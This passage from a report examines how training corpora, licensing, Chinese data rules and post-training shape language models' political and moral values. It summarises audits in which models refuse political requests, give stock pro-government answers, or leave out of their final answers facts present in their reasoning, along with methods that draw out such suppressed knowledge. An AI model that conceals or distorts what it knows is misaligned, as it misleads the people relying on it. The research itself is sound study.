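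Similar models exist for other periods and languages. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of historical text, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained models on about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, mostly from periodicals, and warns that the models produce antisemitic statements.

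Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of such a model's attitudes in *Time Machine Experiments*. They took twelve moral questions from old opinion surveys, on subjects such as contraception, spanking, interracial marriage and women in high political office, and turned each into an unfinished sentence. A model completed each sentence 25 times, adding a one-word judgement and then a reason.

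Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave opposite answers to ten of the twelve questions. For example, talkie answered that interracial marriage is "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". In an experiment with 240 participants, those who talked to talkie came away with a lower opinion of the morals of people a century ago, while those who talked to GPT-5.5 hardly changed their minds.

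Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested questions, including four from a list of survey questions on which public opinion had moved furthest, so the result of ten out of twelve is not an estimate of how often the two models would disagree in general. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 trials, so the researchers forced it to choose. Otherwise, part of the difference would have been that one model had an opinion and the other did not.

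It's also uncertain how well talkie represents the people of its time. Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls, and talkie's answers matched the majority view in the oldest available poll on five of them. That is weak support, but public opinion may have changed between the end of talkie's text and the polls, which date from the mid-1930s to 1969. *Chronologic* (2026) adds that the written record is a biased sample of the past and that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds behind them. This matters less to a developer worried about its model's values, since the model will repeat what was in print whether or not most people believed it.

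A bigger problem is that talkie and GPT-5.5 differ in much more than the age of their text. GPT-5.5 is far more capable, and OpenAI shaped its judgements in post-training. Levine and colleagues built a much better comparison, a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computing as talkie, but trained on FineWeb. They compared it with talkie on knowledge, language, arithmetic and programming. Asking both models the twelve moral questions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the text.

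Talkie's post-training further complicates the result. Levine and colleagues used old etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides to teach it to answer questions, but they also had one Claude model rate its answers and another hold conversations with it. They acknowledge that this gave talkie some modern habits. Yakura and colleagues describe the talkie they used as instruction-tuned in one appendix and as having no instruction tuning in another, so it is unclear whether its views on marriage persisted despite this post-training or the model never had it.

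Still, the result is strong evidence for one part of the third premise, that a model trained only on old text can express old moral views. Few developers would use only old text, so it matters more what happens when old text is just part of the corpus.

### Open and government text

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of about 2 trillion tokens, all of it out of copyright or under licences that let anyone reuse it. The collection was then the largest open corpus of its kind, about twice the size of the Common Pile, which is only in English.

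| Part of Common Corpus | Main contents | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | Old books and newspapers | 886 | 44% |
| Government | Laws, court decisions, patent documents, company filings | 407 | 20% |
| Code | Software under permissive licences | 283 | 14% |
| Science | Open-access papers and theses | 281 | 14% |
| Web | Wikipedia, Wikisource, YouTube transcripts, StackExchange forums | 73 | 4% |
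| Semantic | Facts from the database Wikidata, written out as text | 68 | 3% |

Nearly all the journalism in this corpus is old. Newspaper-only collections contain about 370 billion tokens, more than the whole science part. The American papers date from 1690 to 1963 and the German ones from 1794 to 1957. For Dutch works, Spanish books and several smaller collections, Langlais and colleagues kept only titles from before 1884, to be confident that copyright had expired.

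The recent text in Common Corpus comes mostly from institutions and specialists. Documents from the United States patent office make up about half of the government part, and the recent text also includes annual reports that companies filed with the American financial regulator between 1993 and 2024. A model trained on the corpus would be trained on a great deal of text about everyday life in the nineteenth century, but would depend largely on YouTube, Wikipedia and a few forums for everyday life today.

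The mix of languages is also odd. About 48% of the tokens are English, 14% French and 6% German. Latin is fifth with 36 billion tokens, 16 times as many as Chinese and nearly 80 times as many as Hindi. The mix reflects which libraries have scanned and published their collections, and most of those libraries are in Europe and the United States.

The substitute text affects the groups that withhold their writing. Common Corpus includes 12.6 billion tokens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century newspapers in New Zealand and the Pacific, mostly in English. If Māori writers kept all their current work out of training, a model trained on this corpus would still learn about Māori people from the colonial press.

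#### Filtering out old prejudice

Langlais and colleagues recognised that training on old books and newspapers could make models repeat harmful language. They therefore built Celadon, a small model that detects toxic text in several languages, and used it to filter the public-domain material. They trained Celadon on 2 million samples that a modern model had labelled, so its standard for what is offensive comes from that model.

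A filter like this should remove much of the open abuse. It is less likely to catch prejudice in polite language, such as talkie's remark about interracial marriage, which contains no insult. It also cannot add books by people whom publishers of the time ignored, which was Levendowski's main complaint about old text.

Repairing the scans may also change old text. Scanning software often misreads old print, and Levine and colleagues found that training on its raw output was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Langlais and colleagues correct such errors with a language model based on Meta's Llama 3. They say the model can rewrite the text on badly damaged pages instead of merely correcting it. That could introduce modern wording, and perhaps modern attitudes, into old documents. Levine and colleagues avoided modern AI transcription because they found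 that it inserted modern facts.

#### From the corpus to the model

All these figures describe the corpus. Langlais and colleagues also trained two small models on it, but tested them on grammar, story completion and everyday cause and effect, and did not measure their values. A model trained on Common Corpus alone would probably be more old-fashioned and formal than one trained on the web, but this is an inference, and filtering and post-training could both weaken the effect.

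The effect should also be much smaller if a developer adds Common Corpus to a large web corpus. Added to 15 trillion tokens of web text, Common Corpus would make up about 12% of the total, and its old books and newspapers about 5%. If a developer trained on Common Corpus alone, old books and newspapers would make up 44% of the data before filtering. The outlook of open text is therefore mainly a concern for developers that follow the strictest rule and for languages with little else to train on.

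### Text that developers pay for

Licences can supply the recent journalism and books that the open collections lack. The table lists some of the best-known deals from 2023 to 2025. Where the companies did not announce a price, the sums come from press reports.

| Developer and seller | Date | Main languages | Type of text | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the Associated Press (US) | July 2023 | English | News agency archive | Undisclosed |
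| OpenAI and Axel Springer (Germany) | December 2023 | German, English | National newspapers and news sites | Undisclosed |
| Google and Reddit (US) | February 2024 | English | Forum posts | About $60 million a year |
| OpenAI with Le Monde (France) and Prisa (Spain) | March 2024 | French, Spanish | National newspapers | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI and News Corp (US) | May 2024 | English | Newspapers in the US, Britain and Australia | Over $250 million in five years |
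| Microsoft and HarperCollins (US) | November 2024 | English | Selected non-fiction books | $5,000 per title |
| Amazon and The New York Times (US) | May 2025 | English | News, recipes and sports coverage | $20–25 million a year |

Most of the sellers are large companies that publish in English or another major European language, partly because negotiating is expensive. A developer can get dozens of newspapers from News Corp with one contract, but would need a separate contract for every independent local paper and blog. The Justice Department, which supports OpenAI in the New York litigation, also claims that licence fees favour established media.

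Writers often have little part in these deals. HarperCollins asked its authors for permission and split the fee with them, but Reddit kept the money from selling access to posts its users had written for free. So a licensed corpus can include ordinary people's writing, but only where a platform has gathered enough of it to sell.

Licences should still offset some of the losses from opt-outs, because many publishers that refuse crawlers have content to sell. In the earlier example, refusals left 4,000 reliable articles and 909 unreliable ones, so 18.5% were unreliable. If the developer licensed 2,000 of the missing reliable articles, that share would fall to 13.2%. However, some deals only let a chatbot quote or summarise new articles in its answers, which may improve the answers without changing what the model learned in training.

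#### The Dutch national model

A government can pay for text that commercial developers would not bother to license. The Dutch government gave €13.5 million to develop GPT-NL, a language model for Dutch, according to CIO Platform's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026). The research institute TNO is building it with SURF, which provides computing for Dutch universities, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. They had a local example of the legal risk in GEITje, an earlier Dutch model that its developer withdrew after complaints about its training data, as Langlais and colleagues recount.

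GPT-NL's developers began with text they could use freely. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) lists 36 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English, 232 billion of code and 48 billion of German and Danish, so only about 7% of this Dutch model's public corpus is Dutch. Some of the rest comes from Common Corpus, so GPT-NL shares some of that collection's leanings. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) names the Dutch central bank, a legal consultancy and the Utrecht archives among the early contributors of Dutch data, and these are again institutions.

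In July 2025 the Dutch news publishers' association agreed to supply its members' archives to GPT-NL. Silicon Canals reported that these covered more than 30 national and regional titles, that the news agency ANP was also joining, and that the archives should double the amount of high-quality Dutch text. The publishers receive a share of the model's revenue, according to IO+, a Dutch technology news site. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports that the developers call GPT-NL the first AI project to reach paid agreements with all the major publishers in one country.

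This deal is much broader than one with a single newspaper group, because it includes regional papers and competing national ones. It also gives professional journalists a large influence on what the model learns about the Netherlands. If the archives doubled the 36 billion tokens of Dutch in the public corpus, about half of the model's Dutch text would be news. Dutch bloggers and forum users have no association that could sign a similar agreement for them. It is still unknown whether this mix of sources gives GPT-NL different values from a model trained on the ordinary Dutch web, but comparing two such models could answer that.

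GPT-NL is still far from a mass-market product. Its developers released a first beta version in February 2026, and in April Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026) described further testing and development. IO+ reports that it is meant for organisations in fields such as government, finance, healthcare and defence, not for casual conversation. The Dutch national library, KB, planned a trial until mid-November using newspapers, books and magazines more than 140 years old, chosen because they are free of copyright. So few people use GPT-NL that, for now, it can hardly affect the average values Dutch users meet in AI models, however different its own values may be.

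## What Chinese law removes from training data

China makes developers leave out text because of its political content, whether or not the owner objects to its use. A developer that follows these rules and one that respects European opt-outs are both obeying the law, but different text is missing from their training data.

### The rules on training data

The main rules are the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They apply to services for the public in China, but not to research or internal company tools. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises the political parts. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17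 requires services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator before release. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, explains how to check training data. It is formally a recommendation, but one purpose is to support the filing process, so a company that wants to release a chatbot has good reason to follow it. The standard lists 29 kinds of "illegal and unhealthy" information in training data. Eight come under socialist core values, including subversion, separatism, damage to the national image, pornography and "false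 and harmful information". The rest cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and violations of people's rights, such as privacy.

Before collecting text from a source, a developer has to check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the developer may not collect from that source. Suppose a newspaper has 100,000 articles. If 4,000 contain banned material, the developer only has to filter out those articles. If 6,000 do, the developer also loses the 94,000 acceptable articles, such as recipes and football reports.

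A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or a whole open dataset, so the rule is much weaker than it looks. Writing about Chinese politics makes up far less than 5% of a general web corpus such as FineWeb, so it would not disqualify the corpus by itself. The same kind of writing could easily disqualify a human rights group's website.

The developer must then filter everything it has collected. The standard recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each of the eight categories under socialist core values. It also sets these tests:

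| What the developer or assessor tests | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | Not fixed | At most 5% banned material |
| Filtered training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
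| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

These limits allow a lot of banned text. Even the stricter check on filtered data allows 2%, which could be 300 billion tokens in a corpus of 15 trillion. A developer could pass and still have trained on many accounts of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

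The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer can't pass the test by making its model refuse everything about China. The model has to answer many of these questions without harming the national image, which gives the developer a reason to train it on approved answers.

The standard requires developers who need foreign text to combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, but sets no ratio. Text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan counts as foreign.

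### New rules and official corpora

China has kept the 2023 measures and added to them. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, but its AI clause is general and mostly promises better ethical norms and risk monitoring.

Draft rules from December 2025 on human-like chatbots, such as AI companions, told providers to train on datasets "consistent with socialist core values" that reflect traditional Chinese culture. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* described turning this requirement into concrete steps as a major challenge. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). According to Latham & Watkins, the rules forbid providers from generating "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's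 term for accounts of history that undermine its own.

The regulator also intervenes directly. Pan and Xu quote its report on a 2025 campaign, during which the developer Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and set strict standards for its crawling. In September 2026 the regulator announced that ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data and output (Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026)). These are the regulator's own accounts, and they don't show how much text the companies removed.

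Official bodies also supply approved text. In December 2023 the Cybersecurity Association of China, which is close to the regulator, released a corpus of about 50 billion tokens of Chinese text. In 2024 a research institute under the regulator built a chatbot using a collection of texts on Xi Jinping's political thought. But the corpus is only about 0.3% the size of Apertus's pretraining data, so a developer could use all of it and still depend on the web for nearly all the rest of its training data.

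### What audits find

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media. In Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused at most 2.8% of the time.

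Between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot explain most of the gap. Of the four Chinese models, three date from 2023, and only ChatGLM, which refused least, was released before the 2023 measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, and one model is very little evidence.

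The choice of questions can exaggerate the difference between countries. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examined an older set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them, because many were requests for something harmful.

A better method is to change only the country in a request. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition or writing a statement. The versions of each request differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

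| Developers | Refusals about China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests that involved organised action, even in support of the government. They refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in its support, but only 23.6% of requests to express support. This resembles earlier findings on Chinese social media, where censors suppressed calls to collective action more than criticism.

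American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, perhaps because organising there can be dangerous for the user. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful requests and found no statistically significant difference between the two countries' models. The estimated gap disappeared when they left out two American models. The evidence that Chinese models treat China as a special case is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are more cautious about politics in general.

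Chinese models also differ from one another. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of 19 models, included 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the claim that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests based on ordinary claims but only 18% of those based on the critical ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro's compliance rate was 55 percentage points lower for the critical claims. For ten of the 19 models, the difference was less than 10 points.

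Counting refusals misses much of the political control. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,000 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored but three other models treated as safe. R1 refused outright in only 2.7% of these cases and gave a stock pro-government answer in the rest. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) found that one model family's refusal rate fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while its answers moved closer to the government's position. The study used only 32 sensitive prompts and an AI judge to score the slant, so the exact scores are uncertain. Still, the change is what one would expect if developers had to limit refusals as well as banned content.

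### Pretraining, post-training or a filter

These restrictions are part of the composition effect only when they result from text missing from the training data. Developers can also restrict a model in post-training, or add a filter to the running service that blocks certain questions and answers.

Service filters are the easiest to identify. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit in which researchers sent 646 sensitive prompts to R1 through DeepSeek's own service. Sometimes the service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". In other cases, R1's final answer omitted information that appeared in its written reasoning, so the model did have that information.

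A researcher can also avoid the service filter by running an open-weight model on another computer. Naseh and colleagues report that R1 still gives censored answers when run this way, so at least part of the restriction is in the model's parameters.

Separating the effects of pretraining from those of post-training is harder. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that a model cannot supply information that was absent from pretraining unless later training or the user provides it. So if a model sometimes states a banned fact correctly, the developer probably did not remove every trace of that fact from the pretraining data.

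*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) reports this pattern in two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which often gave false answers about Falun Gong, the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, but occasionally gave correct ones. Frank got similar evidence by altering the internal activity of four models while they answered. Three then gave accurate accounts, but the fourth often described the wrong historical event.

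If a model never states a fact, that does not show that its developer filtered the fact out. The fact may be rare in the corpus, or the model may be too small to have learned it. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left little Chinese writing about protests for developers to collect. The state changed this corpus before any AI company used it, so foreign developers who train on Chinese web pages have the same gap in their data.

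Every model Pan and Xu tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese than in English, which is weak evidence that Chinese text contributes to the problem. But the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The form of the response also changed with language. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese but only 2% in English.

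Together, these studies show that post-training and service filters account for much of the censorship. They provide much less evidence about viewpoints than about facts. A model may correctly state that soldiers fired on protesters in 1989 even if its training data contained very few Chinese essays in favour of multiparty elections. To measure the effect of removing such viewpoints, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one on a corpus filtered to the Chinese standard and one on the unfiltered version.

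### What changes abroad

A company outside China that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers avoids the filter on DeepSeek's or Alibaba's service. If it doesn't serve the Chinese public, it also doesn't have to follow the 2023 measures. But whatever the developer trained into the parameters remains in the model and in every product the company builds on it.

A developer that adopts a Chinese model can remove some of its political restrictions by training it further. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes versions of R1 that other developers trained on factual answers to censored questions. These versions refused less and kept their ability to reason. Casademunt and colleagues tried a range of methods on Qwen models, but none eliminated false answers completely. They also found that a Llama model distilled from R1 gave far fewer false answers than R1,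 possibly because the original Llama was uncensored.

Retraining a model on a few thousand corrected answers can teach it what happened on a particular date, but this is a poor substitute for the range of memoirs, journalism and argument that a filter may have removed.

### Is China the permissive side?

On paper, Chinese developers face legal limits meant to protect data rights, although people often argue as if only Western developers did. The Chinese standard forbids developers to collect pages that robots.txt disallows. It also requires them to follow the licences of open datasets and to get people's consent before training on their personal information, which is stricter than Europe's usual approach of letting people object. A pirate library should also fail the 5% test, because copyright infringement is one of the 29 banned categories.

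The standard's tests put much more weight on politics, however. The keyword list must cover socialist core values and discrimination but need not cover copyright. Each political or discrimination category needs at least 50 test questions, while copyright needs only 20. An assessor checks only 100 items of the text a developer collected to see whether the developer ignored refusals. The Georgetown University researchers who translated the standard doubt that China can enforce its stricter parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

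DeepSeek helped draft the standard, about a year after it reported training on e-books from Anna's Archive. Chinese courts have yet to make a developer pay much for copying, so a Chinese developer is probably freer in practice than an American one to use copyrighted books, though clearly less free to use political writing. Which of them has the better corpus depends on the task. Pirated textbooks may help a model with chemistry, where losing dissident memoirs will hardly matter, but the memoirs matter a great deal for questions about Chinese history.

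Both sets of rules can also remove the same text. A foreign newspaper that refuses AI crawlers may publish too much criticism of China to pass the 5% test. Chinese state media that allow crawlers would stay in both corpora and make up a larger share of the remaining text about China.

One objection is that China is only an extreme case of something many governments do. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, very often refused to answer when asked in Russian about political figures. Those refusals alone do not prove that the state ordered them, but governments were directly involved in other cases. In 2024 an Indian minister accused Google of breaking the law after its Gemini chatbot answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The government then told companies to get permission before releasing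 undertested models, and dropped that demand two weeks later. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts after it insulted President Erdoğan. The same month, President Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "ideological neutrality".

These cases suggest that Western and other non-Chinese models are not free of political influence either. But the Indian and Turkish measures applied to models' answers or releases, and the American order set conditions for government purchases. None of them required developers to reject a source because 5% of its text was politically unacceptable.

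## Whether training text shapes a model's values

The Chinese government adds text to the web as well as removing it. Its propaganda officials write articles that newspapers across the country print. If training on these articles makes models more favourable to the government, that would support the third premise, that the corpus shapes the finished model's values.

Waight and colleagues investigated this in six studies, which Nature published in May 2026. Five concern China and one compares 37 other countries. The researchers changed a model's training text and measured the result in only one of the six. The other five can show that propaganda is in the corpus, or that models' answers vary with language and press freedom, but not that the propaganda caused the answers.

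### Propaganda in the corpus

Waight and colleagues began with articles they could trace to official sources. Of these, 530,694 were newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and another 198,872 came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared these with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public corpus derived from Common Crawl, and counted a web page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles.

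About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64% of the total, matched. For pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

A match means that two texts share wording, so a critic's article that quotes an official speech at length could also be a match. One of the paper's comparisons also makes the total look larger than it should. There are about 41 times as many matches as pages from Chinese Wikipedia, but this compares wording copied anywhere on the web with the pages of a single site. When the researchers searched for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way, they found 12 times as many matches for the official articles as for Wikipedia.

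Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer couldn't exclude official propaganda by blocking a list of state media websites. Similarly, removing a newspaper's site from the training data leaves in the copies of its articles on other sites.

CulturaX also predates most websites' decisions to block AI crawlers. Its newest source is a collection released in January 2023, seven months before OpenAI announced its crawler, GPTBot. The amount of propaganda in CulturaX reflects what Chinese officials and newspapers published, and has little to do with Western publishers blocking crawlers.

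OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorised text from the same articles. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the official articles, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it closely reproduced the rest. Five models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The companies had therefore very probably trained on official text or copies of it. This result is not evidence about the models' values, because a model that can recite a party slogan may still criticise the party.

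### Training a model on more propaganda

To test for an effect on values, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on Chinese documents. They trained one model on scripted news, a second on unscripted articles from the state-controlled press on similar topics and from the same years, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They saved a copy of each model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000.

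Every copy then got the same post-training in English so that it could answer questions. The researchers asked each one 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training. If the extra documents had no effect, the new answer would be judged more favourable about half the time.

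After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable nearly 80% of the time. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, but less so. One question shows how far the final versions differed:

| Extra pretraining | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?", asked in Chinese |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds the power |
| 64,000 ordinary web pages | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government |
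| 64,000 unscripted news articles | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| 64,000 scripted news articles | No, it is a democracy |

The versions differed only in their extra documents, so the documents caused the differences in their answers. The scripted and unscripted news both came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar events, so the larger effect of the scripted news must come from how it describes those events. However, the 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. A model whose answers all became only slightly more favourable would score 100%.

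Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, is far weaker than the models people use today. Its original training data contained very little Chinese text and probably almost no Chinese propaganda, so a few thousand articles may have influenced it much more than they would a model already trained on a lot of Chinese political writing. Those articles also came last in its training, and late training text tends to affect a model more than early text does. In a commercial model's training data, such articles are scattered among trillions of other tokens, and the model then goes through much heavier post-training.

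Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but that model dates from 2024. They describe their result as a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely it resembles commercial training. The experiment shows that pretraining text can change a model's political judgements and the change can survive some ordinary post-training. The size of the effect in a current commercial model is unknown.

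### Asking in Chinese and in English

Models tend to draw more on Chinese text when they answer in Chinese, so if propaganda has influenced commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5. They translated each pair of Chinese and English answers into one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing which was originally in Chinese.

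The originally Chinese answer was chosen in 75.3% of comparisons for questions about China and 52.8% for other questions, which is close to chance. So GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

The researchers then used AI judges to compare more models. The Chinese answers about China were the more favourable ones 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for its larger Claude Opus. The larger model from each company showed the larger gap, which is a little worrying, though four models are too few to establish a trend. Some models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when they answered in Chinese.

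Waight and colleagues ran another audit using prompts written by real people, with 822 from WildChat (a public set of conversations with ChatGPT) and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the prompts mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and the answers were again more favourable in Chinese. In a sample of political requests from WildChat, half were for a piece of writing, often a school essay or a text for work, so the slant can reach people who never asked the model for its opinion.

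These audits show that the language of a question changes the answer, because the researchers varied only the language, but they don't show why. Chinese web pages would probably be more favourable to the government even without scripted news, since censors delete criticism and many writers sincerely support the government. A company may also do more of its post-training in English. The models in the main audits date from 2023 and 2024, but Waight and colleagues report replicating the results on memorised phrases, on Chinese and English, and on press freedom with the newest models available at publication.

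### Press freedom in 37 countries

The last study tests whether the pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, such as Denmark, Vietnam and Uzbekistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. They asked four commercial models about 134 questions per country, in both the national language and English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

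The less free a country's press was, the more favourable the answers in its own language were compared with those in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so. Waight and colleagues suggest that newspapers competing for readers may print more negative news.

This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. AI companies may put much less work into post-training in Uzbek than in Danish, for example. Waight and colleagues ruled out some alternatives. The trend did not appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so it does not come from models answering more favorably in certain languages whatever the subject. It still appeared when they compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

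In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a short account for general readers, Waight, Yang and colleagues explain that a government can also influence a corpus by forbidding criticism. This would be much closer to the effect of opt-outs than the Llama 2 experiment is, because it keeps text out of the corpus, whereas the experiment added text. But countries that forbid criticism usually publish a lot of propaganda as well, and the data on the 37 countries cannot separate the effects of the two.

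Institutions other than governments may also influence models in this way. Waight and colleagues did a small study of vaccine schedules, which vary by country, and the results suggest that text from public health authorities influences models. They expect the strongest influence where an institution publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases and writes in a language that has little other text in the corpus and few speakers in other countries. If they are right, refusals should also matter most in small languages, where one newspaper group may supply much of the independent reporting.

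### Who made the model, and what language it is using

Waight and colleagues found that when DeepSeek's R1 and GPT-4o both answered in Chinese, R1's answers were more favourable to China for 99% of the prompts. Both companies could draw on much the same Chinese web pages, so much of the difference probably comes from the political restrictions that audits have found in Chinese models. Developers add many of these restrictions after pretraining.

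*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* found regional differences in how models judge political figures. It also found that a single model could judge the same people differently when prompted in a different language, and that American models differed from one another on progressive values. American developers train on much the same English web, so their decisions about filtering and post-training are a likely cause of the differences among their models.

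A model does not simply take on the values of the people who speak the language it is using. Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese and American models both answer moral questionnaires more like Americans, and that asking in Chinese moved the answers only slightly towards those of Chinese people. In the Llama 2 experiment, training on Chinese news made the model's answers in Japanese, and to a lesser extent Korean, more favourable to the Chinese government. The researchers had added no Japanese text, so Japanese public opinion cannot explain the change. Waight and colleagues instead point to the tokens that Japanese shares with Chinese.

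Language seems to affect which texts a model draws on for a subject. A government that controls the press can change what a model writes about its leaders in the national language, while what the model writes about divorce or euthanasia stays much the same in every language. This may be why differences between languages are large in audits of political favourability but small in questionnaires about general moral values.

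### How quickly post-training changes a model's stance

Post-training is the main alternative explanation for a model's values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked four small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through post-training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive of, opposed to or neutral on the topic.

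Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, changed the models' stances a great deal, and the direction depended on the examples. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of computer-written instructions and answers, hardly changed neutrality but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

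Of the answers about immigration that Bhatia and colleagues sampled, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Nobody designed either dataset to teach a view on immigration, but the models trained on them picked up the tone of the examples. A developer can therefore change a model's apparent values without meaning to, by choosing one ordinary set of examples over another.

The next stage is preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers that people or other models have ranked. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage usually changes values little, because the better and worse answers in standard datasets tend to take the same side and differ mainly in style. But in their results on climate change, one method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 27 percentage points, a substantial change.

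Another experiment used pairs of answers written to take opposite sides, and the effect depended heavily on the training method. When the supportive answer was always preferred, direct preference optimisation raised support on immigration by 53 points. Proximal policy optimisation, another widely used method, had almost no effect because it penalises the model for moving far from where it started.

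These experiments count against a strong version of the third premise. If a few thousand steps of fine-tuning can move a model's stance on immigration this far, they could easily mask the effect of a modest change in the pretraining corpus. But Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out of their study, so they did not test whether two models with different corpora would still disagree after identical post-training.

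### Differences that survive the same post-training

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that. A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to score answers. They use the scores to train an assistant, so a bias in the reward model can pass into the assistant's values.

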